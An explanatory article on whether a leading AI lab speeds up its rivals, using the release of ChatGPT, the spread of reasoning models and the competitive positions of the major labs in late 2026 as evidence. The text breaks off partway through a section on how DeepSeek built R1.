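# Does the leading AI lab set the pace for its rivals?

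## What does it mean for a leading AI lab to set the pace for its rivals?

The pacesetter effect is how much faster rival AI companies move because one company is ahead of them. It concerns the frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the best current level. In late 2026 the best known were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other large American competitors were Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek competed from China. If the effect is large, a lab that moves ahead speeds up its rivals, and a leading lab that stops slows them down. If the effect is small, rivals move at nearly the same speed in either case.

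### From training run to product

A lab first pretrains a model, teaching it to predict text, code and other data on many thousands of chips, usually over weeks or months. It then trains the model further, rewarding it for solving problems, using software tools and following instructions, and teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. After testing, the lab may release the model to customers through a chat application or an interface on which other companies build. Long before any of this, someone has to pay for the data centres and chips. This spending on long-lived assets is called capital expenditure. Because a large data centre takes a long time to build, a lab's pace today partly reflects what it and its backers decided some time ago.

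A lab can use a finished model in-house for months without releasing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research in the late summer and autumn of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released, and linked them to a marked speedup in the company's research.

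### Who was ahead in late 2026

The leader is the frontier lab whose model is ahead on a chosen measure at a given time. The definition has to specify the measure because in November 2026 different labs led on different measures.

On 28 October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and said that it ranked first, with 59 points, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent score that combines many tests (PYMNTS, *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*). Within weeks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed it with 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). However, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led only at its maximum effort setting, and that one step lower the top models tied at 62.

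Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, ranked the models differently. Google held the first three places on Arena's overall board in the week of 16 to 22 November and Fable 5.2 came seventh, although it led the board for web design and front-end programming, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* put the company's own new model first on a test of professional work.

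| Measure, November 2026 | What it ranks | First | A close rival | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined test scores | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 65 | Top models level at 62 with Fable one setting lower | PYMNTS; Mowshowitz |
| Arena, overall | User votes | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 1,527 | Claude Fable 5.2, 1,503 | IT之家 |
| Arena, front-end development | User votes | Claude Fable 5.2, 1,824 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,769 | IT之家 |
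| Agents' Last Exam | Multistep professional tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.2, 5.5 points behind | OpenAI |

Leads have also become short. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, for roughly a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. "The leading lab" of 2026 is therefore a position that several companies have held in turn, and whichever company holds it may not influence its rivals as much as a single company a year ahead of everyone else would.

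### Two ways to speed up a rival

A leader may speed up its rivals through what they learn or through what they fear. The feasibility signal is what rivals learn from the leader's success about what can be built and how. For example, a baker who has failed for months to make a gluten-free loaf rise buys a good one from another shop. She now knows it can be done, and the ingredients list gives her a fair idea of how, so she stops wasting flour on recipes that don't work.

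Competitive pressure is a rival's fear of losing customers, staff or investors, which makes it spend more or release sooner. If one corner shop starts staying open until midnight, the owner across the street may do the same because his customers could otherwise go there, even though he would rather close at nine and has learned nothing new about running a shop.

Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 shows that at least one lab takes the feasibility signal seriously. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic used its right to remove confidential material from the published report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that it removed most of the evidence METR had considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which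 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and risked handing out "a roadmap for others to go faster". A company has ordinary business reasons to keep such details secret, so the redactions do not measure how much rivals would have gained. Anthropic hid the layer of the signal that concerned how it had sped up, but the other layer became public, namely that a lab had roughly doubled its pace, largely with the help of its own models.

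OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6.2 Astra is typical of the evidence for competitive pressure. It compares the model with Claude Fable 5.2 by name, claiming a higher score on professional tasks at 5% of the cost and more than double the pass rate on a legal test. OpenAI is plainly competing with Anthropic for customers. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI trained or released the model any sooner because of Anthropic, since that depends on what OpenAI would have done without that competition.

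The order of announcements is poor evidence of what a lab would have done without its rival. PYMNTS wrote that OpenAI "answered" Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by halving the price of its mid-tier model. But by the dates in the same article, OpenAI launched the cheaper model on Monday 26 October, two days before Google announced Carbon. OpenAI may have been reacting to Google's previous model, which was two weeks older, preparing for the next one, or following a plan that had nothing to do with Google.

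### What a lab takes with it when it stops

If a leading lab makes its rivals move faster, they should slow down when it leaves. The effect depends on whether the lab means to come back. A pause is a halt in frontier training that the lab expects to end, and a withdrawal is a lasting exit. Rivals who expect the leader back in two months have little reason to slow down.

A lab's own share is the fraction of the field's total output that it produces itself. When the lab withdraws, the field loses that share and whatever pacesetter effect the lab had on its rivals. Take-up reduces this loss. It is the speed rivals gain when they can get the departing lab's customers, chips and staff. The exit multiplier captures the net effect by dividing the field's total slowdown after a lab leaves by that lab's own share. For example, if a lab with a fifth of the output left and the field slowed by three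 tenths, the multiplier would be 1.5. A multiplier above 1 means the field loses more than the lab's share, while one below 1 means rivals make up part of the loss.

If the leading lab exits, the two channels fade at different rates. Rivals keep what they have already learned, so the exit can only cut off future signals. Competitive pressure can ease sooner, as long as no other lab takes the leader's place.

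### "Someone else will build it anyway"

The most common defence of working at the frontier is that if one lab stopped, someone else would build the same thing anyway. This may well be right about whether the technology will be built, but as a reason for a particular lab to carry on, it also depends on when. The defence usually assumes that rivals would move just as fast without that lab, so its exit would remove at most its own contribution to the field's progress. If rivals instead get some of their urgency and knowledge from the lab, they may still build the technology after it leaves, but later than the defence implies.

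Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded that the assumption is false for a leader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he announced a delay of at least six weeks to a training run and wrote that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still wants to lead because he thinks the leading company can "pull others upward with more force". His strategy, which he calls the Race to the Top, is to show that responsible practices are possible and let market forces spread them.

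His main example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies soon become more interested in the practice. Here competitive pressure, in the form of the fear of losing staff, encourages safety. But a leader strong enough to make rivals copy its safety practices can presumably make them copy its speed too. Amodei does not deny this. He calls it a real tension that Anthropic has tried to navigate for six years, with many mistakes. His admission deserves some weight because it is awkward for his company's business, but he gives no estimate of either effect, and the essay leaves open which is larger.

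Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and that its safety practices, which he considers woefully inadequate, do too little to make up for this. He adds that a lab can set a good example from second place. Amodei partly agrees, saying in a footnote that the strategy still works for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully. The remaining dispute is about how much more a lab influences safety, and how much more it speeds up everyone else, by being first instead of a close second.

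Many people inside the labs worry that a company which slows down alone will only fall behind. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories said that no single lab could ease off because of "intense competitive pressure". In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes executives asking governments and rivals to impose restraint across the field. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to countries: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

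These statements are about rank and the pacesetter claim is about the speed of the whole field, so both can be true. A lab that stops may drop from first place to fourth while the remaining labs, with less to copy and one fewer competitor to fear, move more slowly than they would have. The petition gives some support to the pacesetter claim, because people who say that pressure from rivals keeps them from slowing down are saying that labs respond to one another. But it cannot show that the pressure comes from the leader in particular. Where several labs are nearly level, those that remain may keep pressing one another after one stops.

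Despite his concession, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and because he expects great benefits from it. He favours slowing down under shared rules.

### Three things that "speeding up" can mean

People who say a lab "accelerated AI" may mean that products came out earlier, that capability improved faster, or that very powerful AI will arrive sooner. Any of these can happen without the others.

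A product release is a business decision about a model that already exists. In October 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Axios reported that on 7 April, while Mythos was still unreleased, Anthropic announced that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Rivals thus had evidence that such a model was feasible well before customers could use it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points to the reverse case, in which Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, in the same season that it postponed the pretraining of a later model.

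Faster progress in capability means that the best models, released or not, improve more in a given time. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae reported that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it counted unreleased models. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

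People who fear or hope for very powerful AI care most about when it will arrive. OpenAI's version of this milestone is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. A rival that launches three months early by cutting its testing short doesn't change the arrival date, unless the launch brings in money or knowledge that speeds up later work. But if a leader makes the whole field progress 10% faster for one year, after which the old speed returns, the field does 1.1 years' work in that year and everything afterwards comes about five weeks sooner.

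Even those five weeks are uncertain. The gain would be smaller if the faster year used up chips or easy ideas that the labs would have used a little later anyway, and larger if better models help to build their successors. Infobae reported that METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that number very uncertain. If it is roughly right, a few weeks gained in 2026 could count for more by the time very powerful AI arrives than the same few weeks gained in 2023.

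## What did rivals change after ChatGPT, and would they have done it anyway?

People who believe that one lab can speed up all the others usually start with ChatGPT. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and within about three weeks Google was moving staff onto products to compete with it. By the end of 2023, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese search company Baidu had released chatbots or language models to the public, and Microsoft had added OpenAI's models to its search engine and office software. But all five companies had built such models, or invested in a company that had, before ChatGPT's release. What they did in 2023 counts as a pacesetter effect only to the extent that they would have done less, or done it later, without ChatGPT.

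### From the "code red" to Gemini

OpenAI's staff did not foresee how many people would use ChatGPT. Willison (2023) quotes an account in The Atlantic of a company betting pool on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president tweeted that ChatGPT had reached a million within five days. *Big tech is making big AI promises in earnings calls* (Bove, 2023) cites UBS research that put ChatGPT above 100 million monthly users in January.

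Google's management declared a "code red", roughly a call for all hands, in December 2022. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) relayed the news from The New York Times on 22 December. Li's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* added that Google had reassigned teams from research, trust and safety, and other departments to AI prototypes and products until a conference in May. Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023) reported that the two founders, who had stepped back in 2019, had returned to discuss AI strategy with executives.

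All of these articles repeat The New York Times, so together they amount to one source. It is a fairly good source, because the newspaper had internal memos and audio as well as unnamed informants, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes another memo, obtained by CNBC, in which Google asked one of its AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". This is unusually direct evidence of cause, since companies seldom name the rival product they are reacting to. The Decoder reported that, according to people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, Google also wanted to put generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in every service with more than a billion users within months.

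Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the chatbot Bard in a blog post on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2023) described it as a test launch that ran on LaMDA, a language model Google already had. Bard made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope in its first demonstration, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell sharply. At a staff meeting weeks later, an employee called the demo "demoralizing" (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft had meanwhile launched a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, intended to put pressure on Google, and told The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance" (Fortune, 2025).

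The table gives the main steps in order and separates what the companies announced from what others reported about them.

| Date | Company | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google | Declares "code red" and reassigns teams | Internal memos, audio and unnamed people, through the press |
| December 2022 | Google | Brings its founders into AI strategy meetings | Press report of January 2023 |
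| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft | Extends its investment in OpenAI | Company announcement; the $10 billion figure comes from the press |
| 6 February 2023 | Google | Announces Bard | Company announcement |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft | Launches the new Bing | Company announcement |
| 24 February 2023 | Meta | Releases the LLaMA model to researchers | Company announcement |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic | Opens Claude to customers, on the day OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Company announcement |
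| 16 March 2023 | Baidu | Presents its chatbot, Ernie Bot | Company announcement |
| 20 April 2023 | Google | Merges its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind | Company announcement |
| 18 July 2023 | Meta | Releases Llama 2, free for most commercial uses | Company announcement |
| 31 August 2023 | Baidu | Opens Ernie Bot to the general public in China | Company announcement |
| 6 December 2023 | Google | Releases the first Gemini models | Company announcement |

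Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind was the largest reorganisation. Google had run the two laboratories separately since it bought DeepMind in 2014, and Pichai said that combining them would speed up the company's progress. Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world*, written a year after the release, described the change as turning DeepMind from a research-oriented think tank into a product-focused unit. In the same year, Microsoft added assistants it called copilots to its office programs and operating systems, and Meta talked much less about virtual worlds and much more about generative AI. Amazon and Apple did less publicly.

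Few of these companies were growing at the time. Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023 and Meta another 10,000 in March, so much of the early response involved moving existing staff. Bove noted that AI was one area the technology giants were reluctant to cut. Anthropic did grow, from roughly 50 staff in the summer of 2022 to about 500 two years later, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*.

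By April 2023, Alibaba had also joined the companies racing to release a chatbot, and Elon Musk had announced plans for a rival to ChatGPT, according to DW's *ChatGPT sparks AI investment bonanza* (2023).

### The money moved more slowly

The four largest spenders cut capital expenditure or increased it modestly in 2023 and did not raise it steeply until 2024, according to their annual accounts.

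| Capital expenditure, billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 |
| Amazon | 63.6 | 52.7 | 83.0 |
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Microsoft (years ending in June) | 23.9 | 28.1 | 44.5 |

Amazon's figures include warehouses, and much of the fall in its spending in 2023 came from building them more slowly after the pandemic. But Alphabet's spending hardly changed, and Meta's also fell. Microsoft, the company closest to OpenAI, was the only one of the four to increase its spending by more than a few per cent.

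Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* supports a similar date for the upturn in spending. Epoch added up cash spending and new finance leases from the filings of these four companies and Oracle, and found growth of about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Paasa (2026), a company blog, cites Epoch's rate as 72% since the second quarter of 2023 and reports that the five companies spent $140 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Working backwards from that at 72% a year gives about $36 billion for the second quarter of 2023, compared with about $40 billion a quarter in 2022, based on the blog's total of $162 billion for that year. The companies were therefore spending no more half a year after ChatGPT than they had before it.

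Although those totals were flat, spending was already shifting towards AI. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, reported data-centre revenue of $4.3 billion for the quarter to April 2023 and $10.3 billion for the quarter to July. Alphabet's total rose a little later, from $6.9 billion in the second quarter to $11.0 billion in the fourth. So the buyers placed large orders for AI chips within about half a year of ChatGPT's release, and their overall budgets grew after roughly a year.

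If ChatGPT did affect spending, a delay like this would be expected, because companies have to find sites, order chips and secure electricity before they can spend much more. The delay also makes the effect harder to prove, because much else happened that year, including the release of GPT-4.

Spending had been rising fast before ChatGPT. The four companies' combined capital expenditure was $94.2 billion in 2020, according to a chart on Voronoi, a site for data graphics. By 2022 it was about $151 billion, an increase of 60%. Another 60% increase would have taken it to about $240 billion in 2024, but the companies spent about $219 billion. By this crude comparison, ChatGPT had added nothing to spending by the end of 2024. The comparison probably understates ChatGPT's effect, because much of the earlier growth came from pandemic demand for online shopping and cloud computing, which the companies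 did not expect to continue. Still, crediting ChatGPT with the 2024 spending requires assuming that budgets would otherwise have stayed well below the old trend.

Private investors moved faster. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in generative AI at about $25 billion in 2023, roughly eight times as much as in 2022, and at about $34 billion in 2024. Start-ups can receive money within weeks of an investor's decision, and a popular product can change investors' minds. However, a few very large deals make up much of these totals, and the biggest, Microsoft's, has its own history. DW also cites a Deutsche Bank figure of nearly $180 billion for corporate investment in AI, but this covers AI of every kind and is weak evidence of the response to a chatbot.

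### What was under way before the release

Google already had large language models of its own by December 2022. It had announced LaMDA in 2021 and had let a group of novelists try a writing tool that used it, as O'Brien reported. In April 2022 it had presented PaLM, a much larger model. Axios judged that Google's internal progress had matched or exceeded OpenAI's before ChatGPT's release, and UBS researchers quoted by Bove thought the two companies' models were more alike than different. On Alphabet's earnings call of 2 February 2023, Pichai said, "We’ve been preparing for this moment since early last year". He had an obvious reason to tell investors that ChatGPT had not caught Google unprepared, but LaMDA and PaLM partly support his claim.

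The other companies had also started earlier:

- OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, so GPT-4 cannot have been a response to ChatGPT's success.
- Microsoft had signed a $1 billion deal with OpenAI before the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI in late 2020. In October 2022 The Information reported that the two companies were in advanced talks about more money.
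- Anthropic began work in early 2021 and had trained a version of Claude by the summer of 2022.
- Baidu had been developing its Ernie language models since 2019.
- Meta had released a large language model to researchers in May 2022 and a public chatbot, BlenderBot 3, that August.

Meta planned to increase its AI spending before ChatGPT came out, though the order of events can suggest otherwise. In October 2022, five weeks before the release, it told investors that AI capacity would account for nearly all the growth in its capital expenditure in 2023. It wanted the capacity largely for recommending posts and short videos. In February 2023, Bove reported that Meta was spending more on AI and had redesigned its data centres to support it. Meta lowered its planned total after ChatGPT's release, partly because the new data-centre design cost less to build.

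Before December 2022, Google lacked the will to release a chatbot. Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that it would not be "responsible for us to be the people driving that", referring to letting the public produce text and images in bulk without controls. Three months later, Google announced Bard. The leaked memo explains this quick change of policy, and nothing in the technology does. Pichai said in October 2025 that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, because the product still had many problems (NDTV reported the remark). Pichai made the decision, but he also had reason to present Google as nearly ready.

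Google kept some of its caution. In June 2023 Pichai was still saying that the company was taking its time in adding AI to its products, and gave the example of a parent who asks for the right dose of a painkiller for a small child (Fortune (2023)). Fortune also reports that search brought in more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60% of Alphabet's revenue. An unreliable answer in search could cost the company far more than one from an experimental chatbot, so Google could release Bard quickly and still move slowly with search.

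Changes in interest rates and chip supply also complicate the comparison. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in 2023. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow for data centres and make distant profits less attractive, so they cannot explain why investment in AI grew. They may well explain some of the restraint of early 2023, and if so, they hid part of ChatGPT's effect. Chip supply both encouraged and delayed spending. Nvidia began shipping the H100, a much faster chip for training AI, in late 2022, and the labs would have wanted it with or without ChatGPT. Demand then exceeded supply for most of 2023, which pushed some of the spending into 2024.

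### Did Anthropic's restraint delay anyone?

Anthropic could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did, but it chose not to release its first Claude model. That decision is the closest thing in this period to a test of what happens when one lab holds back.

Anthropic's earliest account of its decision about when to release Claude is *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published three months after ChatGPT. It says Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began to deploy the model once the gap between Claude and "the public state of the art" had narrowed. Anthropic also says there that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress.

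Dario Amodei has since put more weight on the danger of a race. Perrigo, who dates the end of training to the summer, wrote that Amodei held Claude back to avoid triggering one and quoted him as saying the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei attributed a delay of roughly six months to uncertainty about the model's safety and reluctance to start a race. In February 2026 he told a podcast that Anthropic had feared "an arms race" and had probably given up the lead in consumer AI as a result (NDTV). The accounts differ by a season on when the model was ready, but in all of them Anthropic had a usable chatbot first and deliberately held it back.

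The cost makes the motive more believable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied language model releases as a case of costly signalling, in which an actor shows its intentions by doing something expensive. But such a signal slows only rivals who see it and also choose to hold back.

OpenAI seems to have released ChatGPT early because of a rival. Daily Sabah's June 2026 report *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* cites four unnamed people who say that OpenAI heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot in mid-November 2022. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as they could, and they released ChatGPT two weeks later. OpenAI had earlier considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. If this is right, the product that set off Google's "code red" was itself a hurried reaction to a model that Anthropic had decided not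 to release.

The account should be treated with caution because the informants were recalling events from more than three years earlier. Both companies were preparing to go public when the informants spoke, and some of them may have cared how the story came out. But the account fits The Atlantic's 2023 report that the launch was so low-key that many OpenAI employees did not notice it. It is also consistent with Amodei's remark on the podcast that a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were.

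Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in the summer of 2022 did not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT. By Daily Sabah's account, it did not even remove the pressure on OpenAI, because a rumour was enough to create that pressure. But the public race may have started later than it would have if Anthropic had released Claude that summer, and Amodei thinks the world "probably" gained a few months. That assumes a chatbot from a little-known company of about 50 people would have caused the same stir as ChatGPT, which nobody can know.

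Like Anthropic, Google held back. It had a capable chatbot but was unwilling to release it first. OpenAI ended the delay for all of them by releasing ChatGPT, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers within four months. In these conditions, one lab's restraint can postpone a race, but only until another lab with a good enough model releases it to the public.

### Why GPT-3 had caused less alarm

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was a larger technical step than ChatGPT. It had about 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2, and it could do many tasks when given a few written examples. Anthropic, whose founders had led the work at OpenAI, later called it arguably the first modern "large" language model. ChatGPT used a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and hold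 a conversation. Specialists already knew the training methods, since OpenAI had published a paper on them in early 2022.

Yet no company is known to have declared an emergency over GPT-3. One reason is that GPT-3 was harder to access. OpenAI at first offered it only through a programming interface, to developers it had approved from a waiting list. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021, but most people still had no reason to try a tool for programmers. ChatGPT was a free website that anyone could sign up for. Fortune stressed this when it compared the launch with those of the iPod and the iPhone, neither of which was the first product of its kind.

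ChatGPT's presentation also mattered. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a user who typed a question might get an answer or a list of similar questions, and getting good results took practice. ChatGPT replied to questions, used earlier messages in the conversation and could correct itself when asked. This made it look like a competitor to a search engine, whereas GPT-3 had looked like a component that other companies might build into their software.

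But free access alone was not enough to make a chatbot popular. Meta's BlenderBot 3 had been open to the American public since August 2022, and it drew modest interest and some mockery. ChatGPT's answers were good enough that people came back. ChatGPT was new because it combined a capable model, a conversational format and free access, and rivals with good models of their own could copy the last two quickly.

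The response to GPT-3 came from researchers. In the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, Google, DeepMind, Meta and Baidu all trained large language models, and a group of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic. GPT-3 showed that a much bigger model trained on text would be much more useful, which experts could learn from a paper. ChatGPT taught Google's researchers little about how to build a chatbot, but it showed the company's managers that a hundred million people would use one and put up with its mistakes.

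ChatGPT was also the first such product to frighten the owners of a large existing business. Some analysts thought the fear excessive even in early 2023. Dexter Thillien of the Economist Intelligence Unit told O'Brien that ChatGPT's answers were too inaccurate and too expensive to produce to seriously threaten Google's search business. Google reorganised anyway. So much of its revenue came from search that even a small chance of losing it justified a large response. OpenAI was in a similar position in December 2025, when it declared its own "code red" as Gemini gained ground (Fortune (2025)).

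### Caused, brought forward, or coming anyway

ChatGPT most probably caused the sudden change in how Google decided what to release. Google's position in early November 2022, the memo that names ChatGPT and the announcement of Bard came so close together that no other explanation fits as well. ChatGPT probably also led Google to reassign staff. It probably caused much of the rush of private money into generative AI start-ups too, since investors had known about the underlying technology for two years and had put in far less. Its part in Musk's decision to compete is less certain, because he had helped to found OpenAI and had his own quarrel with it.

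ChatGPT seems to have brought forward several other changes. Google was developing a chatbot, Anthropic had built one but not released it, and Baidu had the models to build one. All three would probably have released something eventually, although Anthropic had tied its timing to what others did. ChatGPT may also have brought forward Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind, though this is less certain. Google already had a reason to combine the two laboratories, since both were training large models and competing for its chips, but it had kept them separate for nine years and merged them less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

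Without ChatGPT's release in November 2022, OpenAI would still have released GPT-4, and Microsoft would very likely still have invested more in OpenAI and launched a new Bing, which ran on an early version of GPT-4. This limits how much anyone can attribute to the November release alone. If OpenAI had kept to its plan of launching its assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, Google would have faced a stronger product only fifteen weeks later, and would presumably have declared its "code red" then. OpenAI's readiness to release its best models to the public influenced rivals more than the November release itself did.

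ChatGPT's effect on capital expenditure is the hardest to determine. The companies were already spending more each year before its release, faster chips were on their way, and the later increase came only after GPT-4 had strengthened the case for building. ChatGPT's clearest contribution was to show that ordinary people wanted the product, which helped executives justify larger budgets to their boards and shareholders. It probably made some of the 2024 spending happen sooner and may have increased the total, but the yearly figures are not enough to separate its effect from that of GPT-4 or the new chips.

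## How much does seeing that something works help rivals build it?

ChatGPT showed Google's managers that the public would use a chatbot, but it taught Google's researchers little about building one. A leader that does something technically new can teach its rivals more. They may learn any of four things from its success:

- that the goal is reachable at all
- which approach reached it
- how the method works in detail, down to the settings of the training run
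- what the finished model's answers look like, in large enough numbers to train another model on them

If a lab sells a model and publishes nothing about it, rivals still learn that such a model can be built. As customers, they can also collect the model's answers, though the lab may hide the most useful part. Rivals can often guess the approach from how the product behaves. For example, a model that pauses for half a minute before answering a maths question, and costs more when it pauses longer, is probably doing extra computation during the pause. The details of the method are the easiest to keep secret, but employees who know them may take that knowledge to a rival when they change jobs.

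If the lab doesn't release the model either, rivals have only rumours and guesswork, which are sometimes enough. A rumour about Anthropic's unreleased chatbot seems to have hurried OpenAI into launching ChatGPT. The New York Review of Books recounted in 1995 how the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics, and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project.

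### When a demonstration changes a rival's decision

Suppose an untested approach costs $1 billion to try. A rival thinks it has a 20% chance of working and would be worth $3 billion if it did. The expected return is 0.2 × $3 billion − $1 billion = −$0.4 billion, so the rival doesn't try it.

Then the leader tries the approach and succeeds. The rival now puts its own chance of success at 90%, because its team could still fail. The prize has shrunk to $2 billion, because the leader already has some of the customers. The rival's expected profit is now 0.9 × $2 billion − $1 billion = $0.8 billion, so it invests. If the prize for coming second were below about $1.1 billion, the expected return would not cover the $1 billion investment, and the rival would still decline. A demonstration therefore attracts fewer followers in a market where the first company keeps nearly all the customers.

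Competitive pressure lowers that threshold. If the rival would lose $0.5 billion of its existing business by not investing, and a successful model would prevent that loss, a second prize of just over $0.6 billion is enough to make it invest.

Some rivals would have invested even without seeing the leader succeed. With a $3 billion prize, that includes any rival that already put the chance of success above one in three. The leader's success may still save such a rival money by letting it drop other approaches. Seeing the leader succeed matters most when several rivals have the means to follow but doubt that the approach works.

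Even a rival that doubts a system will work may invest once the cost falls far enough. If it sees a 20% chance of winning $3 billion, it would pay up to $0.6 billion for the attempt. If the attempt costs $1 billion today and the cost falls by a quarter each year, it would cost about $0.56 billion in two years, and the rival would then invest without having seen anyone succeed. In that case, a demonstration by the leader would bring the investment forward by up to two years.

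### From o1 to its rivals

The spread of reasoning models is the best recent case for comparing these numbers with what labs did. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and its written working is called a chain of thought. Labs train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the kinds of attempt that earn a reward become more likely.

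OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported scores on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems on average. With one attempt at each problem, o1-preview solved 45% and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74%.

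In the post, OpenAI named the approach, reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or the rewards. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary, citing "competitive advantage" as one of several reasons. Rivals therefore learned that the goal was reachable and roughly how to reach it, but they did not get the details of the training method or the raw chains of thought, which would have been the most useful output to copy.

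The post also included two graphs, one showing o1's exam score rising steadily as OpenAI used more computing power to train it, and the other showing the score rising as the model spent longer on each problem. For a rival with money and chips that was deciding whether to commit a large budget, the graphs may have been the most valuable part of the post, because they suggested that spending more on the approach would keep producing better models.

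| Date | Lab | Model | What the lab disclosed at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview | Approach, scores and graphs; raw reasoning hidden |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | Scores and visible reasoning |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | Downloadable model and visible reasoning; little about training |
| 19 December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental) | Visible reasoning; no recipe |
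| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | Downloadable model and a paper on the training method |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | Detailed technical report; no downloadable model |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Visible reasoning; no recipe |

DeepSeek released a preview ten weeks after OpenAI's o1-preview, and released R1 a little over four months after o1-preview. *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a set of course notes from RLHF Book, calls R1 "a surprisingly fast o1 replication".

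### How DeepSeek built R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training in detail. DeepSeek started from its general language model, V3, and first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero. It used reinforcement learning alone, without showing the model any worked solutions written by people.

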